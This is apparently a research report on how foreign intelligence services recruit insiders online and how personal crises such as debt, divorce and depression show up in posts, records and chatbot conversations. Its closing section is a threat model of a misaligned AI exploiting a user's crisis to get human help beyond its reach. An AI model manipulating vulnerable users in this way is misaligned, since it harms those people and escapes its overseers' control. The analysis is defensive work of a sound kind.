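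*Counterintelligence Unit, FBI Issue Warning* (Gertz, 2025) reports that the US counterintelligence center issued its warning in April 2025 and that the FBI repeated it on X. The center told readers to distrust flattery, haste and salaries too high for the work. It also advised agencies to offer departing employees mental health, financial and career support, which suggests it thought hardship made people easier to recruit. That November the Army's intelligence chief sent a similar warning to more than a million people.

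One of the firms contacted a former senior State Department official and offered money for an analysis of US plans for Venezuela. A few weeks later, US forces captured the country's president. "They knew their target well here," the official told Nextgov/FCW (*Now accepting applications — for classified intel*, 2026).

Other attempts were much cruder. A month after the FBI's seizures, FDD's *Suspicious Firms Still Seek Professionals With Military and Government Experience* (2026) described four more sites, all registered that year. One listed phone numbers reserved for film and television, someone else's charity number, and "recent" publications dated months in the future. FDD had no firm evidence that Chinese intelligence ran the sites. Wary applicants will leave an obviously careless site, so those who continue may be the ones who need the money too much to check.

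In November 2025 Britain's security minister said that MI5, the domestic security service, had identified two LinkedIn profiles being used on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security, under the names Amanda Qiu and Shirly Shen. A researcher for a member of parliament had received a job offer in poor English from one of the profiles, according to Antena 3's *MI5 arată cum spionii chinezi păcălesc militari și angajați din guvernul britanic*, a Romanian report that drew on the BBC.

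### How many approaches succeed

| Figure | Who counted |
|---|---|
| More than 20,000 people in Britain approached covertly online | MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, in October 2023 |
| Thousands of job advertisements | Five Eyes agencies, as reported by The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* |
| More than 100 suspect websites | Max Lesser, as reported by Nextgov/FCW |
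| More than 400 résumés sent to one fake company | Dickson Yeo, speaking to US investigators |
| At least five US cases announced in 2025 | Nextgov/FCW, from Justice Department announcements |

These figures cannot be combined into a success rate because they cover different countries and years, and only MI5's counts people approached. MI5's figure does not separate the people who ignored a message from those who replied, and outsiders cannot check it.

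Yeo's plea statement identifies one recruit, an officer, who came through his advertisement, out of about 400 applicants, though there may have been others. When Yeo was arrested, the officer had not knowingly worked for China or been asked for classified information.

There were five cases in 2025, nearly all of which began with contact online, compared with one or two cases in a typical earlier year. But several of the alleged offenses started in 2024 or 2022, so the layoffs cannot explain them. Prosecutors may also have become more active. If a worker dismissed in 2025 sold secrets, the case might not reach court for years.

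Prosecutors said the seized sites had persuaded US officials to sell sensitive information, according to Defense One's *China used websites to target security-clearance holders, officials say* (2026). The Five Eyes agencies mentioned prosecutions, lost jobs and revoked clearances, but gave no numbers. Lesser told Nextgov/FCW that he saw signs that some approaches had worked, but did not know how many people had been drawn in.

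Recruitment through acquaintances also continues, so a count of online approaches would miss cases like Jian Zhao's. A former soldier recruited Zhao, an Army sergeant who pleaded guilty to conspiring to sell military information to buyers in China, as Hindustan Times' *US soldier pleads guilty to charges of selling sensitive military data* reported.

The rarity of willing insiders defeats an employer's screening test, but it is much less of an obstacle to a foreign service, which needs only a few replies. An employer that wrongly suspects 2,000 people may damage 2,000 careers, while a recruiter who misjudges 2,000 people has mostly wasted some messages. The recruiter also doesn't have to predict who is willing, since people who aren't interested won't apply. His main risk is exposure. FDD found its four sites after Bill Hayton, a China specialist, asked publicly whether one of them was a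 front.

### Distress or access

Most of the evidence suggests that intelligence services choose people for their access. The Five Eyes agencies describe recruiters who rank résumés by likely access, and Yeo himself searched for people who had it. Lesser told Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, that China's recruitment of government employees has typically focused on people with access to sensitive information. In May 2026 a supposed consultant from Singapore reportedly offered $10,000 to a staff member of the US House committee on China, whose job alone was enough to make him a target.

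*MI5 Warns Over 100 Academics Helped China's Espionage Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that MI5 addressed its October 2026 warning to British academics who had contributed to the China General Technology Research Institute. They were more likely selected for their expertise than because of hardship.

Distress seems to matter more once contact has begun. Someone without a salary has more reason to answer an advertisement and less reason to question generous pay, and his troubles give the recruiter something to sympathize with. The U.S. Army's *Foreign Intelligence Recruiting U.S. Gov't Employees* warns that job insecurity increases the risk of exploitation. That is plausible, but people who lose their jobs also have more time to read job advertisements, whether or not they are desperate.

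Researchers could separate the effects of access and need by comparing dismissed employees with colleagues who had the same access but kept their jobs. If intelligence services approached both groups equally often but the dismissed employees replied more often, access would explain the targeting and need the higher reply rate. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

### Volunteer or recruit

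The first approach is easy to identify when the outside party is an embassy, but harder when an intelligence service posts a job advertisement. The service acts first, but it addresses no one in particular, and the applicant makes the first personal contact without knowing who will read his résumé.

Applied literally, the test gives odd results in these two cases. Yeo's Army officer sent in his résumé, so he would count as a volunteer, though Yeo never told him that a foreign government would get his report. Mallory would count as a recruit because he was contacted first, on LinkedIn. Yet he took precautions against surveillance before he had met anyone, brought samples and bargained over payment, much as a walk-in might. A more informative record would show when each person first suspected whom he was dealing with, and who first suggested handing over secrets.

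Earlier volunteers had to think of espionage themselves and find a way to make contact, as Pelton did when he telephoned an embassy that the FBI might have been watching. A dismissed analyst who answers the advertisement only has to apply for a job, and his new employer can introduce the idea of selling secrets gradually through the reports it requests. If he has already left the government, he has no colleagues to notice a change in him and no supervisor to respond, so half of the critical-path model no longer applies.

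## What language and digital traces reveal about personal crises

An analyst may reveal trouble by marking himself "open for work" on LinkedIn, but most people with a failing marriage or a growing debt do not announce it. In *Inspecting Vulnerability to Depression From Social Media Affect*, a study of the Chinese platform Weibo, 77 people told researchers they had been through a stressful event, but only about 10% of them had mentioned it in a post. Software for detecting crises therefore usually has to infer them from indirect signs, such as small changes in wording or traces of website visits.

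### Breakups

For *Evidence of an impending breakup may exist in everyday conversation*, Seraj, Pennebaker and Blackburn (2021) collected over a million posts by 6,803 people who had written about a breakup in a Reddit forum. The posts dated from up to a year before the breakup to a year after it, and some were in forums about sports, cooking and travel. People's wording began to change up to three months before the breakup. They used "I" more and articles such as "the" and "a" less, which the researchers interpret as a shift from analytical to more personal thinking. The changes appeared even when people were not writing about the relationship. For most, the language took about six months to return to normal.

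Researchers usually study breakups by asking people about them later, and Seraj told Inverse's *Love bytes* that such accounts may be unreliable. Dated posts help establish the order of events, whereas Thomas Dolce could not say whether his mother died before or after he began spying. The six-month recovery is also relevant to Lenzenweger and Shaw's question of how long a stressor keeps raising the risk, although a person may write normally again while still paying a divorce lawyer.

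Seraj and colleagues compared averages, and they do not report how often the markers would correctly identify one person. A shift that is clear across thousands of people can be smaller than one person's ordinary variation from week to week. Everyone they followed had been through a breakup, so the posts cannot show how often the same changes appear in couples who stay together. UT Austin's *use of pronouns may show signs of an impeding breakup* (2021) reported a similar pattern for divorce and a weaker one for upheavals unrelated to relationships. Depressed and anxious people also use "I" more often, so a rise in someone's use of the word may reflect a coming separation, illness, or just more writing about themselves.

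### Depression

Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, asked patients at a city emergency department to share their medical records and their Facebook posts. Of the 683 patients, 114 had a recorded diagnosis of depression. The researchers compared each of these with five patients who had none, using only posts from before the diagnosis. Patients who went on to receive a diagnosis wrote more about themselves, sadness and loneliness, and about hospitals, pain and surgery.

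The model's AUC was 0.69, which means that if someone picked one depressed patient and one other patient at random, the model would give the depressed patient the higher score about 69% of the time. Guessing would get 50%. If a hospital set the model to catch half of the depressed patients, and the scores follow bell curves, it would also flag about a quarter of the others. Because there are five times as many of the others, about 70% of the people flagged would have no depression diagnosis.

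Among patients with enough posts, the model's AUC was 0.72 for posts from the six months before the depression diagnosis and 0.62 for posts from three to nine months before it. Eichstaedt and colleagues call the second result a modest prediction of future depression. Some of those patients may already have been depressed when they wrote the posts, since doctors often record the illness late. The model may also have partly learned to recognize people who are often in hospital.

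Depression is hard to separate from other kinds of unhappiness. *Head versus heart*, an analysis of 3.4 million Facebook posts by 2,986 people, found that lonely and depressed people write in very similar ways. The posts predicted depression with a correlation of 0.31 and loneliness with one of 0.20, accounting for about 10% and 4% of the variation in each.

Recent language models do much better when people write at length about how they feel. In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) used conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by their employer, Slingshot AI. They started with 3,953 users who had filled in the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that scores depression from 0 to 27, with 10 as the usual cutoff. They adapted Qwen 3.5 27B, an openly available model, to estimate a user's score from their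 first week of messages, then tested it on 422 people whose conversations it had not seen.

| Severity on the questionnaire | People | Placed in the correct band | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal (0–4) | 29 | 1 (3%) | 6.4 |
| Mild (5–9) | 54 | 31 (57%) | 3.1 |
| Moderate (10–14) | 92 | 46 (50%) | 3.4 |
| Moderately severe (15–19) | 120 | 54 (45%) | 3.1 |
| Severe (20–27) | 127 | 51 (40%) | 5.0 |

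The AUC at the cutoff was 0.88, far above the Facebook result. But the model placed only 183 of the 422 people (43%) in the correct band, and 88% within one band of it. It tended to score people too close to the middle, and it gave 10 of the 29 people with minimal symptoms a score at or above the cutoff.

At that cutoff, the model caught 92% of the depressed users and wrongly flagged 36% of the others. Those rates suit a mental health app, where about 80% of the people tested were over the cutoff and 91% of those the model flagged were too. With the same error rates in a workforce where 10% were over the cutoff, only 22% of the people flagged would be depressed.

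The conversations were real, but AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6, estimated some of the questionnaire scores used for training. The researchers had actual scores for 3,111 training users and added estimated ones to expand the set to 5,524. They tested the result only against real questionnaires, which also contain errors. A language model that checked the transcripts found that what users said contradicted their questionnaire score in 10% of cases, and in a third of those with minimal symptoms. The checker may have been wrong at times, but some people probably deny on a form what they tell a chatbot. An employee would have even more reason to do this on a form for his employer.

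### Unpaid bills

Inferences about money have relied less on language. In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020) used information that people leave simply by visiting or registering on a website to predict which customers would fail to pay. Across more than 250,000 observations, these simple variables predicted default about as well as a credit bureau score, and combining the two worked better than using either alone.

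A credit score sorts borrowers into groups with higher and lower rates of default, but it doesn't show which members of a group will fail to pay. A method that is as accurate as a credit score has the same limit. Default is also different from distress. Some people don't pay because they dispute the bill or never meant to pay it, while others in serious trouble pay every small bill on time. The CIA officer with the third mortgage, for example, repaid all his other creditors.

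Traces from a single website visit cannot show that a person's finances have recently worsened, which is what an employer looking for a crisis would want to know. For US clearance holders, inferring this from web traces is mostly unnecessary because continuous vetting already checks financial databases.

### Anger at an employer

Eric Shaw also looked for signs of the critical path in employees' messages. Shaw, Payri and colleagues (2013) built two scales for human coders in *How often is Employee Anger an Insider Risk I?*. The first counts negative expressions, including sarcasm and indirect protests such as "I have always done my best for the Company". The second covers stressors, suspicion, thoughts of revenge, preparations and other signs of insider risk. Three coders applied both scales to 994 randomly chosen emails from the archive of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

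Some negative sentiment appeared in 222 of the emails, or 22%, but signs of insider risk appeared in only 36, all of which were also negative. An investigator who read every negative email would have found no sign of risk in 84% of them. Signs of risk were more common in the angriest emails, appearing in four of the six angriest, but the two emails with the most signs were only moderately negative. These signs were the coders' judgments about the text, and the results don't show that anyone who wrote those 36 emails harmed the company.

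Shaw and colleagues also scored messages from people whose situation they knew. The table gives the averages for some of these groups.

| Writers | Messages or people | Negativity | Insider risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real insiders, before or during their acts | 10 | 48 | 18 |
| Posters in a depression forum | 10 | 98 | 26 |
| Enron employees who complained but took no known action | 13 | 80 | 27 |
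| Random Enron emails | 994 | 1 | 0.1 |

Both scales easily separate the troubled groups from ordinary email, but they don't separate insiders from unhappy people, who scored higher on both. Greg Smith's newspaper article about why he was leaving Goldman Sachs had the highest scores, 163 and 46. This may be partly because the scales count expressions, so a long text can collect more points. The risk scale also gives points for depression itself. The groups are tiny, and a clinician chose the forum posts because they were typical of depression, so the differences between the groups are uncertain.

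Shaw and colleagues cite two threat assessors who distinguish "howlers", who complain and threaten, from "hunters", who plan quietly and may be more dangerous. If that is right, a tool that searches for anger will mostly find the wrong people. Tracking one person's language over time may work better. Shaw's team scored 17 emails from a stalker to his victim on two measures, and both peaked just before he attacked her car. This is a single case, which they chose knowing how it ended.

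*Assessing the Mind of the Malicious Insider*, a paper by members of the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (a US association of agencies and contractors), proposed software that would scan employees' messages for life events, emotions and personality. In its example, the program looks for a word such as "lose" within three words of a word such as "job" and records that the person has lost a job. It might wrongly record a job loss for someone who wrote that he had lost the job sheet.

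They illustrate the method with Chelsea Manning's online chats, in which she wrote that she was losing her job and that her boyfriend had left her. The program would have recorded both events. But Manning wrote these private messages to a hacker outside the Army, after her demotion and after she had sent WikiLeaks most of the records. The example shows that software can find a crisis in text that describes one plainly, but not that the Army could have learned of the crisis in time.

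INSA also claims that some techniques identify a life event in a single message with nearly 90% accuracy, but it cites no study. The figure means little without more detail, because if one message in a hundred mentions a life event, a program that never reports one is right 99% of the time.

Insider-risk programs seem to take a similar view of anger as a signal. According to MITRE's *Sentiment Analysis Research*, mature programs aren't interested in general disgruntlement because it isn't specific enough. Microsoft describes a more modest use of sentiment analysis, which is to reduce false alarms in its software for monitoring workplace messages. The program flags the word "kill", then labels "You really killed that big talk today!" as praise so that an investigator can dismiss the alert.

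Newer language models should handle sarcasm and context far better than word lists, but there seems to be no published test of one on messages from real spies and their loyal colleagues. Researchers often test insider detection on a Carnegie Mellon University dataset of computer-generated records from an imaginary company, with a few malicious employees written in. A model that detects these invented employees may do much worse with a real person who hides his motives. The Enron emails, the forum posts and Manning's chats were real, but the samples of actual insiders were very small.

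### Why accuracy falls with new people

A depression detector that does very well on the people it was built for can do badly on others. In *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, Ishikawa and Duke (2026) tested two published systems, one for Chinese interviews and one for Italian, that scored around 0.95 out of 1 on their own data. When run without adjustment on other sets of interviews, the systems did substantially worse.

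A text model meant to detect depression may learn the topic of a conversation instead of the state of the speaker. Ishikawa and Duke compared a part of a person's interview in which he talked a lot about symptoms with a part in which he barely mentioned them. Text models gave much higher scores to the first part, although he was no more depressed in it. Such a model will tend to miss a depressed person who talks about football. Burdisso and colleagues had earlier found that many models used on a popular set of interviews relied on the interviewer's scripted questions.

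Small tests also make models look better than they are. The official test in the most heavily used set of English interviews has 56 participants. Ishikawa and Duke tried 96 versions of their system, and the version that ranked first on that test ranked 41st when they checked it on the rest of the data. If a developer tries many versions and publishes the best one, its score will partly reflect luck. Some researchers have also included the same person in both the training data and the test data, so their models could recognize the speaker.

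People also express the same trouble in different ways. Tieleman and colleagues cite work by Rai and colleagues, who trained a model on the Facebook posts of White Americans. Its estimates of depression correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.39 among White users and 0.13 among Black users, which means they accounted for about 15% of the variation in scores in the first group and under 2% in the second. An agency that used such a tool on a mixed workforce would learn much less about some employees than about others, and could not tell this from the tool's overall accuracy.

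An employer would be using these models in a setting even less like the one they were trained in. Most were trained on text from people who chose to describe their feelings to strangers or a chatbot, while employees write mainly about work, and to people who can affect their careers. Eichstaedt and colleagues warn that people may change what they write if they think someone is watching. Employees with the most to hide have the strongest reason to do so.

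### Work, money and family together

Because each signal is weak, it seems natural to combine several. The INSA paper draws on Jerrold Post, a former CIA psychiatrist, who thought that a strong marriage could get a person through a bad time at work, and a good job through a bad time at home. Trouble in both at once created a major vulnerability. Post also noted that nearly all the major agents and defectors had acted between the ages of 35 and 45, when divorces and career changes peak. Some later volunteers were younger, including Jeffrey Carney, who was 19, and William Kampiles, who was in his early twenties.

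A second signal helps less the more it repeats the first. Berg and colleagues found that website traces provided information missing from credit scores. Eichstaedt and colleagues added patients' age, sex and posting habits to a model that already used their language, and the predictions did not improve.

Several signs of a crisis can be much weaker evidence when they share a cause. Suppose 5% of employees are in a serious crisis, and that they are three times as likely as the others to show each of three signs: missed payments, frequent absence and gloomy messages. An employee with one sign has about a 14% chance of being in a crisis. If the signs were unrelated except through the crisis, an employee with all three would have a 59% chance. But a sick child can cause all three, and then the second and third signs add little, so the true figure could be much closer to 14%. These are also only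 the chances of being in a crisis, and nearly everyone in a crisis stays loyal, so the chance of disloyalty is far lower.

### What the law allows

Shaw told IT World Canada that organizations cannot legally screen for illnesses such as alcoholism. His 2013 scale gives points when a message shows signs of alcoholism, depression or anxiety, so an employer could use it to identify illnesses it is not allowed to ask about.

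In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act limits such questions to those that are job-related and justified by business necessity. That rule would cover an employer who made staff fill in the PHQ-9, but whether it covers software that estimates the same score from their email is much less clear. Federal law generally lets employers read messages on their own systems, especially with employees' consent. Financial records have more specific protection, since an employer needs written permission to obtain a credit report and may not fire someone solely for having gone bankrupt.

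People with clearances give up some of this protection. They sign releases that let investigators check their records, and since 2016 agencies have been allowed to view their public social media posts, though not to demand their passwords. US medical privacy law mainly covers doctors, hospitals and insurers, so a company that infers illness from its customers' conversations faces a patchwork of rules. Washington State's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company infers from other data, but not when the person is acting as an employee.

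The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data and gives extra protection to information about health. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice decided that the extra protection also covers data that reveals sensitive information indirectly. A depression score inferred from emails would very probably qualify, and an employer would need a specific exception to use it. Consent seldom works, because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse. Information about debt gets no extra protection, and neither does information about a breakup unless it reveals something like sexual orientation.

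The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban only to inference from biometric data, such as face, voice or typing rhythm. On that reading, software may still be used to infer from an email's wording that its writer is angry. The act classifies software that monitors and evaluates workers as high-risk and requires safeguards such as human oversight.

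Intelligence agencies fall partly outside both laws, because the GDPR does not apply to national security activities and the AI Act exempts systems used only for defense or national security. The European Convention on Human Rights still protects employees' private lives. In 2017, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Romanian courts had failed to protect Bogdan Bărbulescu, an engineer whose employer had read messages to his brother and his fiancée on an account meant for work. The ruling rested partly on the Romanian courts' failure to establish whether the company had warned him that it might read his messages.

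## What people tell AI chatbots about their troubles

People who ask a chatbot for help usually describe the problem themselves, because they will get a useless answer otherwise, whereas software that looks for a crisis in someone's posts or bills has to infer it from hints. A man who wants to know whether to file for bankruptcy has to tell the chatbot roughly what he owes and earns, and one who wants help replying to his wife's lawyer may paste in the letter.

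People also mention their troubles when asking about something else. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and gave their rating software examples of users in mild distress. In one invented example, a user asks what he needs to start rock climbing and explains that he and his girlfriend broke up three weeks ago, so a friend suggested the sport. Real users also put private material into ordinary requests. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2024) examined conversations that users had agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT, and found details that could identify someone in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code.

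A crisis described in a conversation may not be the user's own. Sharma and colleagues found long role-plays about characters who were suicidal or abused, and often could not tell whether the story reflected the user's life. Someone may also ask on behalf of a friend, or exaggerate to get a fuller answer. When a user mentions a divorce, the AI doesn't have to infer it from more frequent use of "I", but it still has to judge whether the divorce happened and whose it is.

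### How often the subject comes up

The best-known figures come from the companies that run the chatbots, and the companies count different things. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) began with about 4.5 million conversations on personal accounts. Software removed requests for written content, such as stories, then selected 131,484 conversations (2.9%) as ones in which people had an emotional or psychological need. Most involved coaching or advice about other people, and topics included career changes, romantic relationships, loneliness and stress at work.

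A year later, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) counted conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. The researchers took a million conversations from March and April 2026, reduced them to about 639,000 by counting each user once, and found 37,657 such requests, about 6%. Of these, 27% were about health, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance.

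The definitions differ too much for the figures to show that personal use doubled between the two studies. Neither figure measures distress. A contented employee who asks whether to accept a better job counts toward the 6%, while someone who asks how bankruptcy works, without asking what he should do, does not.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted a sample of ChatGPT messages by topic. The sample held 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of the messages. That category is narrow, and questions about debt or a bad boss may well have been counted in the much larger practical guidance category.

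Counting messages also gives more weight to long conversations. If 3 of 100 conversations are about a marriage and have 30 messages each, while the other 97 have five each, the three about a marriage make up 16% of the messages.

| Subject | Share | Denominator | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional or personal exchanges | 2.9% | 4.5 million Claude conversations | Anthropic, 2025 |
| Asking what to do about one's career | 1.5% | 639,000 Claude conversations, one per user | Anthropic, 2026 |
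| Asking what to do about a relationship | 0.7% | Same | Same |
| Asking what to do about money | 0.6% | Same | Same |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% | 1.58 million ChatGPT messages | Chatterji and colleagues |

The three shares from 2026 multiply each topic's percentage by the 6%.

Personal use of ChatGPT seems to be growing faster than work use. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's analysis of 100,000 conversations, the work-related share of messages on consumer accounts fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025. According to OpenAI's *2026Q1 update*, the balance continued in line with past trends early in 2026. But most non-work messages don't involve a crisis.

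OpenAI has also estimated shares of users rather than messages, but only for the most serious troubles. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week show explicit signs of planning or intending suicide, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that this is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, based on roughly 800 million weekly users.

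OpenAI warns that some users appear in more than one category and that its software has to allow some false positives to catch enough real cases. If the software wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, that would be 400,000 people, a third of the 1.2 million. OpenAI published no similar count for debts, divorces or dismissals, which are far more common in the histories of spies than psychosis is.

The UK government's AI Security Institute found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that a third of about 2,000 British adults surveyed had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the previous year, and 4% did so daily. This is compatible with only a small share of conversations being emotional. If every conversation had a 2.9% chance of being emotional, half of all users would have had at least one such conversation within their first 24. In practice some people have many and others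 none, so the share of users would rise more slowly.

### The study of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied how often a conversation with an AI might leave someone with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that did not reflect their own values. They treated vulnerability as one of four conditions that could make this more likely. The other three were emotional attachment to the AI, dependence on it, and treating it as an authority.

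The researchers randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from consumer use of Claude between December 12 and 19, 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded those with little relevance to the question, such as purely technical work, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated these on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. Other software then grouped similar conversations and summarized each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading transcripts.

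A user with one manageable problem and people to rely on counts as mildly vulnerable. Moderate vulnerability means acute distress or a major disruption that affects the person's ability to make decisions, and severe vulnerability means a situation such as an acute crisis or a danger to safety. About one conversation in 300 involved severe vulnerability, or roughly 5,000 in the sample. The researchers analyzed 31,222 conversations with moderate or severe vulnerability, which would be about 2% of the sample if they analyzed every such conversation.

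They calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 300,000 severe ones. The number of people could be lower, because someone in a crisis may start several conversations in a day.

To check the ratings, a person labeled 50 conversations on all seven of the study's scales. The model chose the same level 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a rater who called everything "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe". The check also deliberately included extra severe cases, so it cannot show how often the model mistakes an ordinary conversation for a severe one.

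The first filter probably lost some real cases. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, it threw out 9% of those that the larger model rated moderate or severe for vulnerability or one of the other three conditions. It was also designed to remove conversations in which the user showed malicious intent. Someone who described his debts and then asked how to sell his employer's secrets might be missing, so the study gives little evidence of how often a crisis and a harmful plan occur together.

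Among the vulnerable users, isolation and troubled relationships were the most common problems, closely followed by poor mental health. Physical illness and material problems such as money and housing came next. Users in the severe group often had several of these problems at once. One summary describes people dealing with some combination of bereavement, medical emergencies, legal proceedings, care of a relative and financial collapse, in conversations of 30 to more than 200 exchanges.

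This resembles Jerrold Post's combination of trouble at work and at home, but it is poor evidence that crises cluster. The rating guide describes a mildly vulnerable user as having a single stressor, so users with several were more likely to get a higher rating. The conversations are more useful for showing how the troubles connect, since a parent who misses payments and work because of a sick child will usually mention the child.

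Most of the vulnerable users had some support, but it had gaps. For example, a user might be seeing a therapist but hiding how bad things were. Strong support was more common than none. In about a quarter of the 3,850 conversations that showed moderate or severe dependence on the AI, the user had no working support, because it was absent or they had rejected it.

What a person tells a chatbot about his friends, family and doctors is relevant to the critical-path model's claims about mitigating factors, because the conversation records it before anyone knows what he will do. But the record may leave out support he has, such as a brother who calls every week.

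The researchers also rated more than 500,000 conversations on which users had given feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Signs of vulnerability rose substantially over that year. The researchers doubt that people's lives had become so much harder. Users may have grown more willing to talk about their troubles, or the people who leave feedback may have changed, but the researchers cannot separate these explanations with the data they have.

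### Why people confide in a machine

Some users in Sharma and colleagues' study called the AI their only outlet. The software's summary of one group includes the phrase "I can't tell any real person this", though phrases in these summaries are illustrative and not exact quotations.

The explanation with the clearest experimental support is that people confide in chatbots because they are less afraid of being judged. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gale Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California had 239 people answer health questions from an animated interviewer. They told some that a computer controlled the character and others that a person did. Those who believed it was a computer reported less fear of disclosing things, made less effort to look good, and showed sadness more intensely. Observers also judged them more willing to open up. Because everyone faced the same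 kind of character, the difference seems to come from whether people thought a human was listening.

Lucas and colleagues later tried the method on soldiers, whose position is closer to an insider's. A small group of American service members back from Afghanistan reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress to a virtual interviewer than on either the military's official health form or an anonymous copy of it. Fear for their careers may explain why they held back on the official form, but it cannot explain why they also reported less on the anonymous one, so perhaps an interviewer that builds rapport draws out more than a checklist does. The effect was weaker in a larger follow-up.

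Neither experiment used a modern chatbot, and people who volunteer for a study know that researchers will see their answers. The findings still agree with what the developers report. Anthropic found that Claude pushed back on users in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations, and thought this might let people raise sensitive subjects without fear of judgment. The company also worried that people could get used to a degree of unconditional support that friends seldom give.

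Availability matters too. On the night Jeffrey Carney crossed into East Berlin, none of the friends he asked would go out with him, but a chatbot would have replied. In Anthropic's 2026 study, some users said they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. Only 22% of those who asked for guidance mentioned another source of help, although many others may have had one and not said so.

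Telling a friend about a debt also has lasting social consequences, because the friend will know about it from then on and may repeat it. Telling a chatbot avoids this, but the company that runs it may keep the conversation, a court may order the company to hand it over, and users generally lack the legal protection they have when talking to a doctor or a lawyer. People seem to respond more to the absence of a human listener than to the existence of a record.

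### What memory and connected accounts add

Sharma and colleagues could see only one conversation at a time, so they could not tell whether a person in distress later recovered. ChatGPT and Claude can now draw on a user's earlier conversations, which gives them information the researchers lacked.

A man might ask a chatbot in January how courts calculate child support, in March whether he can refinance his house, and in May how to word a resignation letter. Each question is ordinary, but the dated sequence looks like a divorce that has damaged his finances and is about to lead him to leave his job. Researchers who work from newspapers and court files seldom have such a record. One might have settled the order of events in Thomas Dolce's case.

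Context also changes what a remark means. Anthropic reports that when a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether his text messages were clingy, it answered that they were not, but that he had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. With memory, a chatbot can interpret a remark in light of months of earlier conversations.

Users can also connect a chatbot to their email, calendar or other accounts. The AI can then read things they never chose to tell it, such as a court date or a lender's final demand, and compare these with what the user has said. For example, a user may say his finances are fine but have unopened emails from a bank. Connected accounts also expose information about other people, such as a spouse, who never agreed to share it.

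Storing more information about users leads to new mistakes. If the AI stores a note that a user is in debt and nothing updates it, the AI may still treat him as a debtor two years after he has paid it off. If a user asks a dozen questions for a sister who is getting divorced, the AI may record that his own marriage is in trouble.

The privacy methods that developers use for research keep researchers from reading individual conversations, but the model has to process the full text to answer. An AI may therefore have a much more detailed picture of one person's crisis than anyone at the company that made it.

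### Clearance holders

People with clearances very probably use AI chatbots as others do. Chatterji and colleagues found that work use of ChatGPT was more common among educated users in highly paid professions, a group that includes many analysts and engineers in the defense industry. People also do work tasks on personal accounts. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* covers only accounts that individuals generally manage themselves, yet it still distinguishes work use from other use.

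None of the developers' figures described here separates people with clearances from other users, so any number for them is a guess. If half of the roughly four million clearance holders used a chatbot every week, and they showed signs of suicidal planning at the rate OpenAI gives for all users, there would be about 3,000 such people a week. This estimate doesn't cover more common troubles. The true rate could be lower, because clearance holders have jobs and have passed a background check, but they might also confide in a chatbot more than other people do, because they have more to lose by telling a colleague.

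Government rules on chatbot use deal mainly with secrets. An employee may not type classified information into a commercial chatbot, but he can still discuss his marriage with one on his own phone at home. A separate US directive requires clearance holders to report certain personal matters to their agency, including bankruptcy, arrests and debts more than 120 days overdue. Someone who, like Ronald Pelton, fears the consequences of reporting a debt may tell a chatbot about it months before he is required to tell his agency.

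In December 2025 the Pentagon gave its staff an official chatbot, a version of Google's Gemini, through a site called GenAI.mil. Users of military computer systems agree to monitoring when they log in, so an employee with something to hide has good reason to keep his troubles off that site. If Lucas and colleagues are right that people speak more freely when they think nobody is listening, an agency that watched only its own chatbot would learn about the least worrying cases.

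Personal accounts may also include details about a person's work. Someone who asks for advice about a hostile supervisor will often describe his job and employer, and may mention a clearance because it affects which jobs he can take. A man in Kevin Mallory's position who asked a chatbot today whether to accept a recruiter's offer would have reason to mention both his career and his mortgage arrears.

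## Whether a misaligned AI could exploit a user's crisis

A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Some of those aims might require a person's help, because an AI cannot walk into a secure building or use a system it has no account on. The table lists each trigger on the critical path, whether an AI would learn of it, and what would keep the AI from exploiting it. Nobody has measured most of this, so the entries are judgments based on the spy cases and what people tell chatbots.

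| Trigger | Would it surface in ordinary use? | How reliably? | What would blunt its misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | Yes, in questions about bankruptcy, loans or budgets | Well for the amount, poorly for how desperate the person is | Debt counseling, and an employer who does not punish people for admitting a debt |
| Divorce | Yes, in questions about custody, housing or letters from lawyers | Well, though the user may be asking for a friend | A lawyer, and friends who know about it |
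| Bereavement | Often, in questions about funerals, estates or sleep | Well for the death, poorly for its effect | Family, time and grief support |
| Career failure | Yes, in job applications and appeals | Well for a dismissal, poorly for a disappointment that only the person regards as a failure | Honest feedback and a realistic next job |
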